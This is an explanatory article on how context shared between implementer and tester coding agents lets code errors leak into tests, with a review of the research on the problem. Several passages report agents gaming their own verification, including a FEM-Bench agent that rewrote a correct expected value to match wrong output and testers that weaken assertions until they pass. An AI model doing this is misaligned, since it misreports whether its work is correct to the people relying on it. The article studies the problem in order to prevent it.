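# Information leakage between tester and implementer agents through shared context

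## Tester and implementer agents and what it means for tests to be independent

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that reads and changes software on request. Some systems divide a programming task between two such agents, an implementer that writes the production code and a tester that writes the tests for it. The purpose is to base the tests on the specification, the statement of what the software must do, rather than on the code. The tests lose this independence when information about the implementer's approach reaches the tester, or when information about what the tests check reaches the implementer. Every test can then pass even though the software does the wrong thing. Both kinds of leak happen easily because the agents tend to share files, messages and sometimes a whole conversation.

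A model's output depends on its training and on its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces that output. A coding agent's context includes the user's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that search files, edit them or run commands. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a cycle in which the model either requests a tool call, whose result is added to the context for another round, or returns a final answer. So when an agent writes a function and then writes tests for it, the function and the agent's explanation of it are usually still in its context.

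In the usual loop, the agent reads a specification and the existing code, writes new code, runs tests, reads the failures and repairs the code until the tests pass. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, gathering context, acting and verifying blend into one another in practice. In the like-button example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. Often the same agent has also written the tests and chosen the expected outputs. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that a passing test suite is then no longer independent evidence, because one system has produced both the software and the proof that it works.

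Giving the tests to another agent opens a second context. Claude Code does this with subagents, which Anthropic documents as specialised assistants with their own instructions, tools and context window. The main conversation is the orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns the work and passes messages along. It writes a message describing the task, and the subagent works from that message without the earlier conversation, then returns a summary. A fresh context is one that contains none of another agent's conversation. Claude Code also has forks, which are subagents that inherit the entire conversation so far. A tester forked from the implementer's conversation therefore starts with the code and the reasoning behind it in its context.

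### Where the expected output comes from

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, divide an executable test into a setup, an input or series of actions, and an oracle that judges the resulting behaviour. A machine can generate thousands of inputs, but someone still has to decide what the program should do with each one. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. The term "test oracle" dates from William Howden's work in 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, note that researchers had worked on generating inputs for nearly four decades but had given the oracle much less attention. Testers can treat a crash as a fault in almost any program. To judge other behaviour, they need a formal specification, documentation, an earlier version of the program or, if none of these is available, a person who knows what the software is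 for.

Suppose an online shop's specification says that shipping is free for orders of 100 euros or more and costs 5 euros for all others. The implementer writes the condition for free shipping as `total > 100`, so the code wrongly charges 5 euros for shipping on an order of exactly 100 euros. A tester that works from the specification writes a test with the input 100 and the expected fee 0, which fails and exposes the bug. If the tester instead takes the expected fee from the code, either by reading the condition or by running the function and copying the result, it writes 5. That test passes until someone corrects the code, and then it fails, which makes the correction look like a mistake.

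Barr and colleagues supply terms for what is wrong with the copied test. They treat an oracle as a function D that accepts or rejects an observed behaviour a, and they compare it with an ideal oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a). The copied test is neither, since it accepts a fee of 5 and rejects a fee of 0. Many tests have only one of the two defects. Liang and colleagues use the example of a function that must return a sorted version of its input without changing the input. A test that checks only the returned order also accepts a function that rearranges the input. A test that requires one particular order for two equal items rejects programs that the specification allows, and such an expectation is a false oracle.

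Copying the expected output from the code is appropriate for a regression test, which records what a program does now so that nobody changes it later without noticing. It is a mistake to treat such a test as evidence that the program meets its specification, but you may not be able to tell from the test file whether the expected output came from the code or the specification.

### Independence as a swap

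Engineers of critical software had the same worry about human programmers and addressed it with independent verification and validation, in which people outside the development team check the product. The standard for this work is IEEE 1012, whose current edition is IEEE (2025). An annex to the 2004 edition, published as IEEE (2005), divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, and NASA uses the same three for its critical software. Technical independence requires verifiers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* adds that they must do so "without influence from the development team". Managerial independence puts the verifiers in a separate organisation that chooses what to test, how and when, and financial independence keeps their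 budget out of the developers' control. Sion and April adapt these three parts to agents. Their technical independence concerns context and model: the tester shares none of the implementer's conversation, rationale or artifacts, and may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the implementer's own loop does not start, configure or stop the tester. Financial independence becomes independence of incentive, because a tester rewarded for passing results has the same incentive as the implementer. Leakage is a failure of technical independence, and a tester that is fully independent in the other two respects can still pick up the implementer's bug from a file.

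With agents it is possible to state technical independence more exactly than with people, because an experimenter can run an agent again with a single thing changed. Hold the specification S fixed, replace the program P by a different program, and see whether the tests T change. A language model samples its output, so the same tester with the same input writes somewhat different tests each time. The comparison is therefore between distributions of tests over many runs, and the tests are independent of the program if

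Pr(T | S, P) = Pr(T | S).

Tests are independent of the program if, given the specification, the program doesn't change the probability of getting any particular set of tests. To check this in the shop example, one could run the tester a hundred times while the repository holds `total > 100` and a hundred times while it holds `total >= 100`. If 4 suites in the first batch and 3 in the second give 5 as the expected fee for an order of 100 euros, that is what one would expect from a tester that occasionally misreads the specification. Counts of 40 and 3 would mean that information about the program has reached the tester, whatever the orchestrator's instructions were.

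P has to stand for everything that varies with the program, including the code comments and the implementer's account of what it did. The tester needs to know what to call, so S has to include function names and arguments; otherwise the equation fails for a trivial reason. S must also come from somewhere other than the program. Liang and colleagues give the example of a docstring, the short description attached to a function, that a model has generated from buggy code. Even if the tester reads only that docstring, a different program would change the docstring and therefore the tests.

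The guarantee is weak. A tester that writes only useless tests satisfies the equation. The equation also doesn't ensure that the two agents make different mistakes. Each may read only the specification and still take "100 euros or more" to mean "more than 100", and the tests then miss the bug even though no information leaked.

### Two directions of leakage

When information passes from the implementation to the tests, the tests come to confirm the code. Sion and April describe a single agent that forms an interpretation Ŝ of the specification S and derives both the code and the tests from it. Wherever Ŝ differs from S, the code is wrong and the tests pass anyway. A separate tester avoids this only if it does not pick up Ŝ from the implementer's code, rationale or tests. Leakage can affect the choice of test inputs as well as the expected outputs. Even an implementer that understands the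 specification perfectly tests only the cases it had in mind while coding, so a tester that follows its reasoning is likely to miss the same cases.

Information that leaks the other way, from the tests to the implementation, harms the code, even when all the tests are correct. The loop ends once the suite passes, whether or not the program is correct. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a suite than satisfy the specification, because a suite samples only a small part of the possible inputs. Suppose the implementer in the shop can read two tests, one with a fee of 5 for an order of 60 euros and one with a fee of 0 for an order of 150. A function that returns 0 for exactly 150 and 5 for everything else passes both, but it overcharges nearly every customer with a large order. The faulty `total > 100` also passes both. An agent that repairs its code until the tests pass can produce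 such a program without intending to cheat, because it stops at the first program that passes. A pass on these two orders then reveals little about any other order, so the suite loses its value as a sample, and only tests that the implementer has not seen can restore it.

Leakage in each direction therefore needs its own barrier. Hiding the code from the tester does not stop an implementer from fitting its code to the tests, and hiding the tests from the implementer helps little if the tester copied the expected results from the code.

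Test-driven development, a practice much older than coding agents, deliberately shows the implementer the tests. The programmer writes a failing test and then just enough code to make it pass, so the test acts as a precise part of the specification. The test cannot copy the code because the code does not exist yet. However, passing those tests is weak evidence about anything they leave out. A team can address this while still writing tests first by adding a second suite that the implementer cannot access. In their experiment, Sion and April gave the implementer the specification and a small set of visible tests, then judged the result with a hidden suite for the same specification.

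### Measuring whether tests are any good

A test suite spoiled by leakage can still pass, so researchers check suites by running them on programs whose faults they already know.

A seeded fault is a bug that someone puts into a program on purpose, and a test suite finds it by failing on that program. Sion and April used 46 seeded faults in three small services. Each fault was a single edit to a correct program, and the visible tests still passed after the edit. The implementer's own tests found 85.1 per cent of the faults, averaged over five runs. A tester with the same underlying model, but in a fresh context with only the specification and the class name, found 90.6 per cent. The difference came from two of the services; on the third, both found the same 14 faults out of 15. One of the bugs that the implementer's tests never caught involved the key that prevents a double charge when a customer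 retries a payment. The implementer had correctly tied the key to the user, but had written no test that would fail if a later edit tied it to the login session. All the implementer's programs were correct, so these figures measure how well the tests guard against such edits, not how many real bugs they would have found.

Mutation testing automates something similar on a large scale. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite rejects. Four mutants of the shop's correct rule might replace `>=` by `>`, replace `>=` by `==`, change 100 to 101, and change the fee from 5 to 6. Tests at 60 and 150 euros reject the second and the fourth, so the score is 50 per cent. Adding a test at exactly 100 euros, with an expected fee of 0, raises the score to 100 per cent.

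The result depends heavily on which program the tool mutates. If it starts from the implementer's faulty `total > 100`, one of the mutants will be `total >= 100`, which is the correct program. The copied test, with its expected fee of 5, rejects that mutant, and this raises its score. Sion and April avoid this problem by mutating a reference implementation, a program they take to be correct. Even then, the implementer's own tests missed about one seeded fault in seven, despite a median mutation score of 95.2 per cent.

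The false-oracle rate measures the opposite error, tests that reject correct behaviour. Sion and April define it as the fraction of tests that fail on the reference implementation. A suite of five tests for the shop, one of which requires a fee of 5 at 100 euros, has a rate of 20 per cent. In their experiment, 7 to 11 per cent of the testers' tests initially failed on the reference, but most of these tests were sound. The software that ran them called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed an argument crashed, which caused 282 of the 323 failures. Genuine false oracles made up 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of the tests, and most of them required behaviour that the specification leaves open. The rate can also miss invalid tests, because a test that requires such behaviour passes if the reference happens to behave that way.

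Even a low rate of false oracles can matter, because one is enough to hold up a release. The tester that worked from the specification alone had a genuine false-oracle rate of 1.9 per cent, yet its tests would have blocked a correct program in 6 of 15 runs.

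## How reading the implementation changes the tests

The implementer's code can reach the tester through a forked conversation, an open file or a summary, and its effect on the tests depends on how the tester uses it. Liang and colleagues, who surveyed 95 publications and other records on test generation, distinguish two uses. A tester can read code as context, to find out which modules to import or how to construct an object. It can also take the expected outputs from the code, but then the tests depend on the program they are supposed to check. Allowing only the first use is hard because the lines that show how to call a function are usually next to the lines that compute its result. The survey does not measure how often testers copy expected outputs. Measuring that requires experiments in which a model writes tests with and without the code.

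### From faulty code to a passing test

A tester with no specification, or a vague one, has to infer from the code what a function is for. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. The method `StringUtils.equals` should return true when two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if one is a `String` and the other a `StringBuilder`, two of Java's text types. A buggy version returned false for such a pair because its comparison accepted only another `String`. A language model given this version wrote a test that expects "abc" in one type to differ from "abc" in the other. The code gave little sign of a bug, since a programmer might well want a comparison that takes the type into account.

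Even with a clear specification, the tester needs an expected value for every input, and it is easier to take that value from the code than to work it out from the specification. In the shop example, the tester can get the wrong fee for an order of 100 euros either by tracing the condition `total > 100` or by running the function. A tester that traces the code may notice the mistake, whereas running the function accurately reproduces it. Liang and colleagues point out that the output of a trusted program can serve as the expected output, but running the program under test only shows what that program does.

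The code also affects which inputs the tester chooses. A natural way to test a function is to write one test for each branch, which for the shop could mean orders of 60 and 150 euros. Suppose the specification also sets a fee of 12 euros for deliveries to islands, and the implementer forgot it. A tester that works branch by branch will never test an island address, because the code has no branch for one. Its tests may therefore have all the right expected values and still miss the error.

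Finally, a tester may damage a correct test after it fails. Liang and colleagues note that an assertion failure is ambiguous because the fault may lie in the test, the program, the environment or the tester's reading of the requirement. Suppose the tester correctly expected a fee of 0 at 100 euros and the program returned 5. If the tester assumes the program is right, it may change the expected fee to 5, or weaken the assertion until it requires only that the fee is not negative. Either change lets the buggy program pass the one test that had found the bug. Liang and colleagues cite work by Li, Yu and Yuan on a "self-repair trap", in which repeated repair favours assertions that are easier to pass. A tester can fall into this trap without opening the source file, because it only needs to see the program's output.

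Fixing a missing import or a badly constructed object carries no such risk, so Liang and colleagues want different evidence for repairs to a test's setup than for changes to its expected result. They propose starting several repairs from the same failing test, with one limited to the setup, and then judging the finished suites on programs not used in the repair. A higher pass rate alone would not show whether a repair had corrected the assertions or weakened them.

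### Experiments with correct and buggy code

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests for the same programming tasks, using five different prompts. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and several small open models, all long since superseded. The 470 tasks were short Python problems from three benchmarks. The researchers kept only tasks for which at least one model had written a wrong solution, and used one of those wrong solutions as the buggy code in the prompt. They counted a buggy program as detected if it failed at least one test that the benchmark's correct solution passed. The percentages below are averages over the three benchmarks, for the same buggy programs that appeared in the prompts.

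| What the model received | Tests that pass on the correct solution | Buggy programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description and buggy code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Buggy code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

For a tester that already has the description, adding buggy code turned a suite that was mostly right into one that was mostly wrong. Detection fell much less, from 69 to 63 per cent, because a single good test is enough to expose a bug. However, the good test then sits among many that reject the correct program, and an implementer that repairs its code to satisfy all of them will introduce new errors. The description helped the models find the bug, since detection was 21 points lower without it, but it did nothing for the share of valid tests. (The figures for Llama 3 are identical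 under the two prompts with buggy code, on all three benchmarks, which looks like an error in the data. It is one model of 11 and cannot explain the pattern.)

The row for correct code is only limited evidence that a tester should read the code, for two reasons. First, the tests were checked against the same program that was in the prompt, so a test that copied its output was certain to pass, yet the share of valid tests was only 1.5 points higher than with the description alone. Second, correct code has no bugs to find, so the detection rate measures how well the tests guard against later mistakes, which is the purpose of a regression test. Huang and colleagues similarly say that generating tests from code suits mature software, but that on new code it tends to build existing errors into the tests. They recommend giving the model only the description when nobody can vouch for the code.

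The same study compared tests written for a model's own code with tests written for code from elsewhere, on the same tasks. The share of valid tests was lower when the code was buggy than when it was correct, by 17.1 points for code from elsewhere and 8.5 points for the model's own code. The models varied widely, and for a few of them the gap ran the other way, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result does not support the hope that a second agent will read the implementer's code more critically than the implementer did. The gap may be smaller for a model's own code because the model would have made the same mistakes in its tests anyway.

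There is less evidence from real repositories. Huang and colleagues started with almost 1,000 bugs from open-source Python projects but kept only 41, because for most of the others the models wrote no valid tests from either version of the code. On those 41, buggy code cut the detection rate from 13.5 to 7.1 per cent when a suite counted only if all its tests passed on the fixed program. When the researchers counted every valid test, even from suites with some invalid ones, the rates were 35.3 and 31.0 per cent, a smaller difference. The projects had no task descriptions, so the experiment could not show how a tester with only a specification would have done.

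Huang and colleagues also reported that 34.8 per cent of tests passed on the buggy program when the model had read the buggy code, and 26.3 per cent when it had read the correct code, in both cases without a description. They took a pass on the buggy program as a sign that the code had misled the model. Zhao and colleagues object that buggy and correct programs behave alike on most inputs, so many of these tests are valid. They run each test on both the buggy program and its fixed version. In the shop example, four tests cover the possible results.

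| Order and expected fee | Faulty program | Corrected program | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros, fee 5 | passes | fails | misguided: requires the bug |
| 100 euros, fee 0 | fails | passes | effective: exposes the bug |
| 60 euros, fee 5 | passes | passes | valid, but does not reach the bug |
| 60 euros, fee 0 | fails | fails | wrong, but not because of the bug |

Zhao and colleagues applied this scheme to 11 models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. They used 318 Java methods with 233 real bugs from 17 projects, and compared tests written from the buggy method with tests written from the fixed one. Models given the buggy code wrote significantly more misguided tests and fewer effective ones. Most tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed version, which supports their objection to the older measure. After reading the buggy code,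 the models also assigned relatively higher probability to tests that assert the wrong behaviour, so the misguided tests were not merely the result of chance in sampling. Pipelines that run and revise the tests over several rounds showed the same effect.

Using a better model may not solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues found no strong correlation, on one benchmark, between how well a model writes code and how easily buggy code misleads it. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that withholding the code from the tester is more dependable. They had a model describe in a docstring what the method should do, without quoting the code, and then gave the tester the docstring instead of the code. The tester wrote fewer misguided tests and more effective ones. Adding the docstring while leaving the buggy code in the prompt did not help much. In a stronger variant, the model first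 looked for logical mistakes and missing checks and then described a corrected method. When the original code had no bug, tests written from the docstring raised about as many false alarms as tests written from the code, and covered about as much of the code.

However, such a docstring still depends on the code, so it can help only where something else reveals the intention. For example, the name `equals` strongly suggests that two identical texts should count as equal, but nothing in `total > 100` shows that the shop wanted to include orders of exactly 100 euros. For a rule like that, the tester needs the original specification.

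Information from the program can also leak into a written specification. Liang and colleagues describe a study in which a model wrote expected results from requirements and a bare outline of each method, without the code. However, the researchers had written those requirements by comparing the buggy programs with their repairs, so the requirements were probably clear on exactly the points where the programs went wrong. An ordinary specification may not be clear on those points.

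### Agents that checked their own work and failed

Coding agents do more than answer a single prompt, and newer models may behave differently from older ones. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied agents that could run and revise their code. Their benchmark, FEM-Bench, consists of programming tasks in finite element analysis, which computes, for example, how a structure bends by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted 17 tasks five times each in two software environments, for a total of 1,020 runs. The agents had a detailed specification and checked their own work before submitting it. In 249 runs, the submitted program failed the benchmark's independent evaluation, and the researchers analysed why the agents' own checks had not prevented this.

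In 71 of the 249 cases (28.5 per cent), the program and the reference values in its tests shared an assumption or error that the agent had never validated. For instance, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in a task about how metal hardens under load. It used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. In 30 cases (12.0 per cent), the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test, or its reading of the result, and left the program as it was. In a related task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress it had written with a calculation that matched the program's incorrect output, and the program then failed three of five checks.

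Language models assigned these labels using a codebook that the researchers wrote after reading more than 20 failed runs. The codebook gave definitions, criteria and examples for six kinds of failure, and the researchers refined it in trials with model judges. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) judged each case separately and could give it several labels. They received the task, the record of the agent's actions, the submitted program, the reference program and the benchmark's results. All three chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, reassessed the evidence in the other 145, with instructions not to decide by majority.

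The three judges agreed fairly well on the two labels that matter most here. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 for shared errors and 0.72 for changed tests. The fourth model somewhat influenced the totals, since the original judges had applied the shared-error label in only 23.4 per cent of their individual judgments. The judges also knew that every program was wrong and what the right answer was, which makes it easier to find fault with a test. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have misclassified some cases.

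The percentages apply only to failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues excluded successful runs and 94 runs that ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent had used up its token budget. If an agent uses the same untested assumption in its program and its tests, and the assumption happens to be right, the run will succeed and be left out of the analysis. The 71 cases are about 7 per cent of all runs, but nobody knows how many successful runs also relied on a shared untested assumption, so we cannot use the figures to estimate how much such an assumption raises the risk of failure.

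Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful of the six models, account for 45 of the failures. Only one of those involved a changed test, compared with 29 of the 204 failures by the other four models. Shared errors made up about 30 per cent of the failures in both groups. The numbers are small, but they suggest that stronger models are less inclined to change a test to fit a result, though they still repeat their own misunderstandings in their tests.

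The most common problem, found in 182 cases (73.1 per cent), was that the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. This had little to do with copying. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 175 cases (70.3 per cent), the agent relied on general checks that a wrong program can pass, such as whether a matrix was symmetric. Both problems occurred together in 137 cases. These results led the researchers to try separate coder and tester agents, which achieved the highest success rates they observed.

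### Tests without real assertions

Testing too little is also common outside the laboratory. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five coding agents wrote them for 2,807 open-source repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers counted all changes to a test file within one pull request as one test patch, which gave 86,156 patches, and used a program to search the added lines for assertions. The program classified 80.2 per cent of the patches as weak, meaning that they contained no assertion or only checks such as whether a result exists, a condition is true or the code called a certain function. Patches that compared values, or checked for errors, types or contents, counted as strong.

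The figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a patch that changes two lines of an existing test file may contain no assertions even if the file has many. For newly created files, where the patch is the whole file, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65 per cent of all the pull requests, so it heavily affects the overall result. The program agreed with the researchers' classification on 86.7 per cent of a sample of 384 patches. Maintainers still merged 72.6 per cent of the pull requests that contained only weak tests.

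The 80.2 per cent does not measure leakage, because the data contain no record of what the agents had read before they wrote the tests. An agent that has seen only the specification can also write a test that calls a function and checks only that something comes back. The classification also obscures copied values. The test that requires the shop to charge 5 euros for an order of 100 counts as strong because it compares a value, even though that value came from the bug. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an equality check may check the wrong property, and they cite a 2024 study by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis in which assertions from language models frequently recorded what a program did and not what it should have done.

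In one of the weak categories, snapshot tests, the expected value is known to come from the program, because the test stores the output of one run and compares later runs with it. Patches with snapshot tests were rare. When the researchers counted them as strong, along with patches whose tests only check calls to other functions, the overall share of weak patches changed by less than one percentage point.

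### Telling the causes apart

Every test could pass on the shop's faulty program for at least three reasons. The tester may have copied the fee of 5 from the code, misread the rule just as the implementer did, or never tested an order of 100 euros. An information barrier prevents only the copying, so it is worth finding out which happened.

Running the suite on a corrected program shows whether it lacks a test for the bug or contains a wrong expectation. If all tests still pass, none of them reaches the bug. If one fails because it expects a fee of 5, the tester either copied the value from the code or misread the rule. The repeated runs described earlier, with the corrected code or no code in the tester's context, show which happened. If the expectation mostly disappears in those runs, it came from the code, but if it appears as often as before, the tester misread the rule.

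The experiment by Huang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many test errors come from reading the code. When the models saw only the description, about 28 per cent of their tests failed on the correct solution, and these errors cannot have come from the code. When the models also saw the buggy code, the share rose to about 53 per cent, so reading the code accounts for some 25 percentage points. The additional errors may not all be copies of the bug, since confusing code may also cause other mistakes.

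The analysis by Hamdi and colleagues does not separate errors an agent copied from its program from errors it made by misunderstanding the task in both the program and the test. Both are labeled as shared errors. Kimi K3's wrong material parameter looks like a misunderstanding, and a second agent with a fresh context might have made the same mistake. The 30 cases of changed tests are closer to copying, because the record shows that the agent altered the test, or its interpretation of the result, after seeing what the program did.

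Hamdi and colleagues also had models write tests from a specification, without the reference program or any means of running code. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. The average success rate ranged from 34.7 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing the programs, with 87.1 per cent correct, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests succeeded. Tests can therefore be poor even when there is no implementation to leak, and a model's coding skill does not reliably predict its testing skill.

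A missing test can still result from leakage if the tester left out the island address because the code did not mention islands. Detecting this requires comparing the tester's chosen inputs across the repeated runs, as well as the expected values. Copying can also affect the tests when the program is correct. A tester that has read a particular sorting function may write a test that expects equal items in the order that function happens to return them. This false oracle goes unnoticed as long as the suite runs only on that program. Liang and colleagues recommend running each suite on several correct programs written in different ways, and reporting the share of these it rejects alongside the share of faulty programs it catches.

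## Conversation history and orchestrator summaries

An agent that has just written the shop's shipping function still has the line `total > 100` in its context when it starts on the tests. A tester in a separate conversation doesn't have that line, but its instructions often come from an agent that has read the code, so the implementer's mistakes can still reach the tester.

### What the tester receives

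In the simplest arrangement, a user asks an agent for a function and then, in the same conversation, for the tests. Before requesting the tests, the user may tell the agent "you are now an independent tester" or tell it to ignore the code, but neither instruction removes anything from the agent's context. In Claude Code, a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions, has the same limitation when it runs in the main conversation.

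A fork starts with a copy of its parent's conversation and, according to Anthropic's documentation, the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation), tools and model. Current versions of Claude Code let Claude start forks on its own by default. Anthropic's example is a fork that drafts test cases while the user continues with the implementation. Forks are cheaper than fresh subagents for work that needs the same background, because Claude Code can reuse the stored processing of the shared text. A fork can work in its own copy of the repository, but that only keeps its file edits separate from the parent's.

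A subagent with a fresh context receives its own system prompt, the delegation message Claude writes for the task, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instruction files, and a snapshot of the repository's state with its recent commits. The instruction files and the snapshot may both describe the implementation. The subagent does not receive the files Claude has already read or the notes in the main conversation's automatic memory. If a user gives a subagent its own memory, it starts each task with up to 200 lines of its earlier notes, so a tester may start with notes on how an earlier version of the function it is testing behaved.

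| What is in the tester's context at the start | Same conversation, with or without a new role | Fork | Fresh subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request in its original words | yes | yes | only if the delegation message quotes it |
| The implementer's code and reasoning | yes | yes | only what the delegation message repeats |
| Project instruction files | yes | yes | yes, unless the user switches them off for this subagent |
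| The main conversation's memory | yes | yes | no |

A fresh subagent can still open the source file unless something prevents it. A subagent also keeps its history when the orchestrator resumes it, so resuming the one that wrote the code and asking it for tests has the same result as using one conversation for both jobs.

Anthropic advises users to stay in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context. This is reasonable for saving time, since a fresh subagent has to gather the background again. But when tests are supposed to check the implementation, much of that shared context is information the tester should not have.

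### Experiments with shared and separate conversations

An early paper, *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compared a system of separate agents with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in one conversation. In the multi-agent system, a programmer agent wrote the code, a test designer agent wrote tests from the task description without seeing the finished code, and a Python script ran the tests and returned any errors to the programmer. Both setups used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and a test counted as accurate if the exercise's reference solution passed it.

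| Who wrote the tests | Accurate tests, HumanEval | Accurate tests, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that had just written the code | 61.0% | 51.8% |
| A separate test designer | 87.8% | 89.9% |

The separate designer's tests also ran more of the lines in HumanEval's reference solutions, 87.5 per cent against 72.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the code may have biased the single agent's tests, so that an edge case missing from the code was also missing from the tests. They also suggest that doing two jobs may have divided the agent's attention. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because the separate designer had not seen the code and had only one job.

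The prompts may also have mattered. The designer was prompted specifically for basic, edge and large-scale cases, and Huang and colleagues credit their prompts for the designer's advantage over other systems. With the same model, two other methods that generated code and tests together reached 47.0 and 67.1 per cent accuracy on HumanEval, so accuracy can vary by 20 points between methods even when neither separates the tester from the code.

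Giving the code to a tester with a fresh context and no other job can isolate the bias. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, did this with five models and three collections of Python tasks. They had each model write ten solutions per task and kept one faulty solution, choosing bugs that were hard to expose. The models then wrote tests in a fresh session from the description alone, in a fresh session from the description and the faulty code, or in the conversation where the code had appeared. A bug counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The table gives the drop in detection, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone.

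| Model | Code added to a fresh session | Tests requested in the coding conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The drops average 13.2 points with the code in a fresh session and 12.7 in the coding conversation. (Konstantinou and colleagues give 11.7 for the coding conversation, which does not match their own five figures.) These are large losses, since tests written from the description alone found only about a quarter of the bugs. Adding the coding conversation made little difference, so the code alone accounts for practically the whole drop. This suggests that bias explains at least part of the AgentCoder result, although the models and the measure of success were different.

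The experiment may understate the effect of a real coding session. Its conversation consisted of a request, a program and a second request, and the researchers had inserted the faulty program as the model's answer. A coding agent's conversation may also contain hours of reasoning for a particular reading of the specification, and nobody measured how much that reasoning adds to the effect. All the programs were faulty, so the figures don't apply to a tester that has seen correct code.

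Neither the number of tests nor the lines they covered explain the difference in detection. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the faulty behaviour less often than tests written after seeing the code, yet they detected more bugs. The tests written after seeing the code must therefore have reached the bug more often with a wrong expected output, as when a test uses an order of exactly 100 euros and expects a fee of 5. Konstantinou and colleagues did not judge the expected outputs directly, but this pattern would be expected if the models had copied them from the code.

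Better instructions did not help. The researchers had models reason step by step before writing the tests, or answer verification questions about the tests afterwards. With the code in the context, the bug detection rate for both methods was still about 13 points lower than for a plain request with only the description. The researchers did not test simply changing the model's role, but there is little reason to expect that to work better, because it also adds instructions to a context that already contains the code.

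The benefit of a fresh session is less certain for code review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score below combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors the reviewer found.

| Reviewer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session with only the finished work | 28.6% |
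| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after a first one | 21.7% |

A fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in that session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song had originally claimed a wider advantage but withdrew the claim after finding that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs. He also excluded one same-session run because he could not confirm that its records were unedited model output. The reviewers in the old session wrote in Korean and those in fresh sessions in English, which may have affected both the reviews and the scoring. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzes the data and points out that the fresh session and the single review also differ in whether the reviewer can see the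 original request.

The two experiments are compatible. In Song's experiment, removing the conversation made little difference, but all the reviewers could still see the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, adding the code without the conversation caused most of the harm. A fresh context therefore seems to help a tester mainly by hiding the code. If the orchestrator pastes the code into the tester's brief, most of that benefit is probably lost.

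### Writing the tests first in one conversation

A simpler remedy is to keep one agent and have it write the tests before the code, as in test-driven development. If the conversation contains only the specification at that point, the agent has the same information as a fresh tester, and its tests should be just as independent.

This advantage can disappear quickly. The agent may plan the function before writing any tests, so the plan already contains the condition `total > 100`. Test-driven development also alternates between one test and a little code, so only the first test comes before all the code. By the time the agent writes a test for island deliveries, it may have written the whole rule for free shipping. It can also change an early test when the code fails it.

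*A Claude Code TDD Skill*, published on alexop.dev, argues that an agent cannot really write tests first in a single context, because it shapes the tests around an implementation it is already planning. The article uses a skill to coordinate three subagents. The test writer receives the feature requirement and the expected behaviour, and returns a failing test. The implementer receives the test and the requirement, and a third agent then tidies the code. The article describes one worked example and reports no measurements of test quality. It does report that Claude used skills more often after a change to the instructions, with the rate rising from about 20 to 84 per cent.

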